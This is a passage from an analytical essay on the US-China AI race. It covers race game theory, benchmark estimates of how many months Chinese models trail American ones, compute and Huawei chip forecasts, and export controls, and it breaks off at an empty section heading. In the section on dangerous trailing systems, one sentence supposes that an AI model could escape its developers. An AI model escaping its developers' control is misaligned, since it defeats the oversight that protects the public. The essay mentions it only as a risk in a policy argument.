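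Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck to this model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) and get a more mixed answer. They assume two countries, a disaster that harms both equally, and safety work that slows development. They use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly a small difference in performance determines the winner. It is the inverse of σ, so σ = 0.2 corresponds to a decisiveness of 5. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skimping on safety then does more to raise a country's chance of winning.

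In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, countries that learn they are far apart compete less, while countries that learn they are close cut safety drastically. For one set of parameter values with high enmity, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness is below 6, and secrecy is safer above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology nears completion and researchers become surer of what works. If so, publishing accurate measurements of the American lead could improve safety early in a race and reduce it near the end.

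The paper illustrates this with historical cases. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 of them to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was public evidence of a close race, and President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme new priority. These cases show that governments act on the gap they believe in, though a few chosen examples can't test the model. The missile case also shows that a country can behave like a desperate follower while it is ahead.

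### When both countries' systems are dangerous

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, only the winner can cause a catastrophe. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume instead that both countries suffer a loss c if either one accelerates development, whichever of them wins. In their model, two equal countries each choose normal or accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than a half.

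A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the gain is 16. If c is 10, each country gets 60 when neither accelerates and 50 when both do, but a country that accelerates alone gets 66. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. If c is 20, accelerating alone brings only 56, so an agreement to hold back can last. It can also fail, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 40 by accelerating too and only 24 by holding back. However large c is, a country that holds back alone does worse than if it had accelerated too, because its rival's acceleration imposes the full loss on both.

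The RAND model has no leader, but we can add one using the winning chances from the earlier example. A follower's gain from accelerating alone is then 14.3 at parity, 13.5 at a lead of 0.2 and 3.8 at a lead of 0.6. A follower that is far behind needs only a modest fear of catastrophe to hold back, because accelerating would endanger both countries and it would probably still lose. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the follower becomes less willing to pause as it falls further behind, because it causes danger only if it wins. So a large lead makes a mutual pause easier if trailing systems are dangerous too, and harder if only the winning system is. RAND assumes the former, which seems closer to the truth for loss of control, since a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to escape its developers.

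Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, with some return on their investment in each round. When c is 10, accelerating alone has a net advantage of 6 if AGI arrives in that round. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent a round, holding back is still stable as long as normal development earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 6 more. Holding back is therefore easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, which is a reason to agree early regardless of whose position is improving. This applies only if normal development earns more in the meantime, or if a country that accelerates expects its rival to retaliate by accelerating for good. Retaliation requires each country to see what the other is doing.

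### Two readings of a narrow lead

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, which matched OpenAI's o1, and many Americans concluded that the United States had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, drew the opposite conclusion. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has all ten miles to run, should probably run. If both start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should. A close race makes defeat more likely, and a risk-averse country should want to avoid it.

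This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result. Their model describes what close rivals do without an agreement, while Goldstein and Salib recommend making one. An agreement is also worth more when the race is close. In Roussel and colleagues' model with C = 1, if the two countries are at parity, replacing a race with a mutual pause adds 0.45 to their combined payoffs. At a lead of 0.2, a mutual pause adds only 0.20, because the leader would have paused anyway.

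The main disagreement is about when extra effort helps a country most. In all the models that add luck to a race, a little more speed changes the odds most when the countries are nearly level. Goldstein and Salib think AI may instead have what they call momentum, where each further step ahead is worth more than the last. Being 5 percent better might bring an extra 5 percent of world output, and being 10 percent better might bring 20 percent. Level rivals would then gain little from racing, and a country already ahead would have the strongest reason to continue. Momentum is plausible if AI speeds up AI research, and it would weaken the case that a large lead makes a country careful.

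Some supporters of export controls nevertheless argue that a wider lead would give American companies time to work on safety. Gan explores how much that time could help by modeling the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his illustrative scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been, and six months cuts it to about 60 percent.

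But companies can also use spare time to compete with one another. In the same scenario, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power they put into research, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 4 percent. When only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less. An American lead over China would therefore reduce the risk mainly if Washington bound all the American companies at once. Even then, a lead of six to twelve months would cover only a small part of the 51 extra months, and the United States would need China to slow down too to get the rest.

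## Measuring the present gap between American and Chinese models

Because nobody can measure a model's ability directly, evaluators give models sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and combine the results into a score. They can report either how far apart American and Chinese models are in capability or how far behind the Chinese models are in time. Estimates published in 2026 put the time lag between a couple of weeks and eight months. The evaluators used different tasks, different units and, in some cases, different Chinese models.

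### Epoch's estimate of the lag

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 at 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and calculates how long ago the best American score was last at or below it. It treats scores within one point as equal.

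By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The shortest lag was four months and the longest was 14, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. Every model at the top of the index in those years was American.

The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops. An evaluator who measures it just after a strong Chinese release will therefore get a smaller number than Epoch's average, which counts every day equally.

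Small changes in the scores can also change the measured lag a lot. In Epoch's data from late 2025, the best Chinese score on 1 December was 145.3. OpenAI's o3, from April, had 146.8, so the lag was seven and a half months. Epoch has since raised the score of DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out on 1 December, from 144.6 to 146.5, and raised o3's to 147.3, which makes them equal under the one-point rule. No American model was clearly better than V3.2 until GPT-5 in August, so revisions of less than two points cut the lag on 1 December to just under four months, about half the earlier figure. Epoch's margin of error for V3.2 in the newer data runs from 143.3 to 152.5.

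The newer data compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this is close to a comparison of the two countries. Epoch likens the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so points convert only roughly into months.

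Applying Epoch's daily method to the newer scores puts Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, five months behind when it was released in April 2026. The capability gap was about 6.1 points that day, down from 7.7 in mid-December. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days later, and the gap returned to roughly its December size.

### Why Stanford found almost no gap

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their prompt. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led in March 2026 with 1,503 points. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464.

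Arena's ratings work like Elo ratings in chess. If D is the difference between two ratings, the higher-rated model should win a share of comparisons equal to

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With a difference of 39 points, people would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

The Next Web reports the gap as 2.7 percent, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage is meaningless because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would lower the percentage to 1.6, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4, without changing any predicted result.

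In May 2023, American models led by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points across major benchmarks. Those figures are differences in test scores, so they cannot be compared directly with the later figure of 2.7. Still, the gap became much smaller. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and the two countries have exchanged first place several times since.

A small gap in Arena ratings can mean a lag of several months. If the best American rating rose by 8 points a month, a gap of 39 points would be a lag of about five months, even though most users would hardly notice the difference. Arena ratings also depend on what users ask. Two good models will both answer an ordinary request well, so the vote may depend on tone or layout. Long, difficult tasks show the difference between them more clearly.

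### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluator, runs tests of this harder kind. It borrows a method from exam marking, in which the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

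CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 scored 800, similar to GPT-5 and about eight months behind the leading American models. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would have a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 had an even chance of solving.

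The size of the gap varied greatly from one benchmark to another:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
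| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's own results made V4 look about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, but CAISI estimated that V4 was six months further behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and V4 did far worse than the American models on two that use private tasks, PortBench and a version of ARC-AGI-2. A company can choose which results to publish, and it can train a model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles well-known tests, which is much harder to do with private ones.

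CAISI gives a statistical margin of 28 points either way for V4. American models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress at that rate. The choice of benchmarks affects the measured gap far more than this margin does.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag of about six months. Z.ai, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both at most a few months old, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8.

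CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win, which is a reason to check its work. When it released its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying "American AI dominates". But CAISI publishes its method and most of its scores, and a shrinking lag is not the result the government would prefer. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed. It put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

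### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 calculates that K3 came out 49 days after Opus 4.8, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If K3 had matched Fable 5 in every respect, the lag would have been about five weeks.

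Independent tests gave very different results depending on the task. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports Artificial Analysis' own test results, including those from AA-Briefcase, a private benchmark of office work in which models produce things like spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives Arena's ratings for building the visible parts of websites. The cyber results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

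| Test | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Office work (Elo-type rating) | 1,543 | Fable 5: 1,574; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1,501; Opus 4.8: 1,347 |
| Website coding (Elo-type rating) | 1,679 | Fable 5: 1,631; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1,618 |
| Steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | 17 | Best models: 28.5 |
| Software flaws, out of 41, turned into full control of the target program | 0 | Best models: 20 |

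In office work, K3's rating implies that Fable 5 would win only 54 percent of direct comparisons. K3 was far behind in hacking, where it finished the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven. The Decoder also reports that K3 scored about 39 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, and describes this as far behind the best American models.

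Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind, and probably six. He expects it to do better on benchmarks than in real use. The two institutes' mixed results fit Mowshowitz's view better, because a model that had caught up in general ability should not fail completely at the hardest hacking tasks. However, the institutes called their findings preliminary and tested only cyber ability, so their results don't give an overall lag to compare with the eight months for V4 or the six for GLM-5.2.

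### The Chinese models of autumn 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. According to the company, it scored 1,769 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, while Claude Opus 5 scored 1,849. These are Elo-type ratings, so the difference means Opus 5 would beat GLM-5.3 about 61 percent of the time. This describes the gap better than the figure of about 4 percent in Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*.

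Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October and came closer. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. That put Moonshot ahead of every American company except Anthropic on the index.

Moonshot's own figures were similar. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, it reported 65.7 percent for K3.1 Pro, 66.4 for Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese news report. Artificial Analysis ran the same benchmark and got 67 percent for K3.1 Pro, the highest score it had recorded. On GDPval-AA, K3.1 Pro was rated 20 points below Opus 5.5, which means Opus 5.5 would win 53 percent of comparisons between them. So an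 outside evaluator confirmed Moonshot's claims this time, at least for coding. But a public benchmark can overstate the ability of a model that has trained on similar tasks, no matter who runs the test.

K3.1 Pro's 55 is lower than the 57 that K3 received in July, but Artificial Analysis revised its index between the two scores. The drop therefore does not mean that Moonshot's models got worse. Scores are comparable only within one version of the index. The version described in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* combines ten benchmarks, on subjects from office work and coding to physics and factual accuracy.

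The same difficulty affects the most recent figure. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the index. In October it had been three points behind. Newer American models could explain the wider gap, but so could another revision of the index.

### Other ways to misread the scores

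Some benchmarks have become too easy. GLM-5.2 and nearly every American model in the comparison scored between 95 and 99 percent on CAISI's three mathematics tests. Multiplying a model's odds of solving a task by ten raises a score of 50 percent to 91 percent, but a score of 97 percent only to 99.7 percent. An average that includes many easy tests will therefore make a large difference in ability look small.

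Percentages of test scores have this weakness even when they avoid the Elo mistake. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 percent. These figures suggest the gap is narrowing, but a government can't use them to work out how many months it has left.

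Models can also score higher by working for longer. Mowshowitz points out that K3's published results come from its maximum effort setting, and that it typically produced far more text than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol do in similar tests. Axios describes K3 as 40 percent cheaper than Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost more to run on office tasks and took almost an hour over each one. A low price per word saves little if the model needs many more words. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, did cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. A comparison at equal cost could therefore show a wider or narrower gap than a comparison of the best scores.

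Distillation also complicates the comparison, because a model trained on another model's answers may do well on tasks like the ones it copied and badly elsewhere. The Decoder suggests this as a possible reason for K3's weak hacking results in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Mowshowitz also thinks K3 is partly distilled, though nobody outside Moonshot knows how much. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the ability that comes from China's own chips, researchers and data from the ability that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Benchmarks measure the two together, so two Chinese models with the same score could imply very different catch-up times if American development stopped.

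All these estimates also depend on which American models the evaluators can test. CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 uses only publicly released models, but companies finish models some time before they release them. If American companies waited three months and Chinese companies waited one, the real lag would be two months longer than the published one.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives some idea of the effect, because it includes Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Mythos Preview scored 57. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the American lead on that test, but it adds only two points on PortBench, and GPT-5.5 was ahead of Mythos Preview on the hacking challenges. The hidden part of the lead may be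 largest in the abilities that companies consider too dangerous to release. If they hold back more of their best models over time, the published gap could shrink even as the real gap grows.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

The series that allow a comparison over time all show a shorter lag or a smaller gap than before:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's method, general ability | 14 months (May 2024) | 5 months (April 2026) |
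| CAISI, general ability | 8 months (DeepSeek V4, April 2026) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
| UK AISI, cyber ability of open-weight models | 6 to 10 months (January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (June 2026) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, test performance | 10 to 15 percent (average over the previous year) | 6 percent (June 2026) |

The lag is almost certainly shorter than it was in early 2024. The evaluators used different tests and had different interests, and none found a longer lag. Epoch's and CAISI's results both fit a lag of four to eight months in the general ability of released models in the first half of 2026.

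The trend since late 2025 is much less certain. On Epoch's revised scores, China lagged by about four months at the beginning of December and five in April. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six, but it compares just two Chinese models, and a single strong release could account for the drop. The four measures are also not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models and some of the same benchmarks. K3 and K3.1 Pro suggest that the lag continued to fall after June, especially in coding and office work, but neither has an overall estimate in months from Epoch or CAISI. Nathan Lambert observes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (August 2026) that American companies have far more resources but seem unable to widen their lead. That describes the published scores well, but it doesn't account for anything the companies have not released.

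A lag of fewer months may still mean a larger gap in ability. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete now doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival can. If the doubling time were seven months, a lead of eight months would mean tasks only 2.2 times as long. Mowshowitz makes the same point about K3. He thinks it is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, but that each month now brings more progress.

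## Forecasting the gap from chips, spending and export controls

Most forecasts of the gap start with compute, because analysts can count chips more easily than they can predict research.

### From compute to months

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the compute that goes into training a frontier model grows g-fold each year. The leader had the follower's present amount L years ago, where g^L = R, so

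L = ln R / ln g.

If R is 10 and g is 5, L is 2.30 ÷ 1.61 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Each time R doubles, L grows by the time training compute takes to double, which is about five months at this rate.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year (g) since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. For R, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records with domestic production figures and finds that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. That makes R about 7.2 and the lag about 15 months, or 13 to 17 months across the interval for g.

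R is less certain than it looks. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that figures for Chinese computing clusters are lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China publishes little about the rest.

### Why Chinese models are closer than that

The evaluators' results for the first half of 2026 fit a lag of four to eight months. If g is 5, a lag of six months would mean the United States had only 2.2 times as much compute as China.

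Much of the difference probably comes from better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that these improvements cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. If Chinese developers have the newest methods, they can match an old American model with much less compute than was used to train it. The leader's effective compute then grows by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 a year, and the lag is ln R / ln 15. If their methods are as old as the American models they are matching, the original formula applies. The actual lag should lie between these two estimates.

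| US compute as a multiple of China's | Lag with old methods (months) | Lag with the newest methods (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 4.8 | 12 | 7 |
| 7.2 | 15 | 9 |
| 11 | 18 | 11 |
| 15 | 20 | 12 |
| 25 | 24 | 14 |

Chinese companies also use chips outside China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. If Chinese companies rented another 5 percent of the world's compute abroad, R would fall from 7.2 to 4.8, and the lag with the newest methods would be seven months. Distillation could account for the rest.

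National totals are also only a rough guide to how much compute any one company can put into a model. Epoch AI points out that the top American developers don't use most of the world's AI compute. A Chinese company that concentrated its smaller stock of chips on a single training run could get closer to those developers than the national ratio implies.

So the calculation is better for estimating how a change in compute would move the lag than for predicting the lag itself. Even that estimate is uncertain, because g may change. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share of world compute within a few years, after which their compute could grow only as fast as total production. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. With g at 2.5 and old methods, the same R of 7.2 would mean a lag of 26 months. China would still have about one-seventh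 of the American compute, but each month of the lag would represent less progress.

### The American advantage in chips and money

The production of new chips favors the US even more than the existing stock does. Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. In its study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000. Nvidia's output for the year would exceed the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, gave as the whole world's capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also counts 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's output for the year.

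Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute. If the United States gets 72 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, and China gets only what its own companies make, the United States would add about 15 times as much AI compute as China that year. The ratio between the two countries' total stocks moves towards the ratio between their new chips, and it moves quickly when production more than doubles each year.

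AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese spending is harder to total because much of it comes from the state. King's College London puts American private investment in AI at about 12 times China's, but it also describes a new Chinese state fund of around $138 billion for AI, chips and quantum computing.

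Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to a Financial Times report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic alone was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute by the third quarter. The six leading Chinese developers also have less income to pay for expansion, earning about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

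The difference shows in individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of 81,000 H100s, which Epoch expects to reach 141,000 in early 2028. The largest known American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028.

### What Huawei can produce

Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the processing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the Ascend's processing power, and Epoch expects the ratio to reach 17.5 next year. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. Epoch expects this to remain true until at least 2030.

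For now, the tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch estimated Huawei's 2026 production by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
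| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The stockpile should run out this year. Epoch then projects Huawei's output from the planned growth of CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and a smaller company, XMC. With only their HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it gets at home, its share would rise to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

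The 1 percent figure is a low estimate for Huawei because it leaves out smuggled memory and the slower memory used in half of this year's chips. Epoch found no sign in Huawei's plans that it will keep using slower memory, but Huawei could change its plans if it is short of HBM.

Epoch's projections beyond 2028 look better for China. If Chinese memory production grows very fast, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's 2028 output, but it would mean Huawei's output was growing about fourfold a year, faster than the world market is growing now. On these numbers, the American advantage in new chips could peak around 2028 and then decline, while remaining very large.

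Futurum, a technology consultancy, predicts in *Escape Velocity* that Chinese AI chips will be free of foreign constraints by 2027 or 2028. It estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million to $4.73 billion in nine quarters. But revenue doesn't show how much of that growth depended on foreign parts. Huawei's best chip in 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, so Epoch's count of components is a better guide to what Huawei can do without foreign parts.

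Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship systems linking up to 8,192 chips this year, while Nvidia's standard unit links 72. But large clusters are harder to program, and Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them.

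Electricity is one of China's advantages, and even Anthropic describes Chinese energy as abundant and cheap. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China's share of world AI compute will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031, which would leave the United States with 69 percent and R at 4.6. The forecast measures compute in gigawatts, which overstates China's share because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 uses 0.7 kilowatts if it runs on about a gigawatt.

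### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 Washington banned those too. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits.

The US extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, but Chinese firms had prepared by stockpiling about 13 million stacks in the last months of that year, according to Epoch's estimate. Huawei also got around $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company. These purchases supported much of its production in 2025 and 2026, so the controls took a year or two to have their full effect.

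The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). On 8 December 2025 it announced it would approve sales of the much stronger H200. McGuire argued against loosening the controls in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the H200s passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

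Few H200 chips reached China at first. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was refusing most deliveries. In August it began to allow some under individual import licences, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. ByteDance and Tencent each had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

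Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the third quarter and then stopped, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Even at $20,000 each, half of what Epoch assumes for a B300, that would be 120,000 chips. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and an H200 has about as much processing power as an H100. The sales would therefore shorten the calculated lag by only about two weeks, though a much larger programme could have mattered.

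The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 could matter more. Earlier controls applied to shipping chips, so a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in Malaysia. The department says the new rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their users (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to get them (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule includes an exception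 for American companies that meet reporting requirements (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026).

The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. That is about four to five times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026. Some of the lost sales would have been to customers with no connection to China, but the forecast suggests that rented American chips may be worth more to Chinese developers than Huawei's entire production of AI chips.

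Congress is also close to acting. In July its members moved to add three bills to the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of showing whether anyone has diverted them.
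- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote a day later, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that his was the last approval needed to include them in the defence bill. Congress has yet to pass that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

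Of the three, the MATCH Act could do the most to slow Chinese production, because the machines that SMIC and the memory makers can buy limit Huawei in the long term. The Chip Security Act may take longer to have an effect. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require the safeguards. Periodic inspections can also count as a safeguard under that version, which could give smugglers time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

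### How much the controls change the lag

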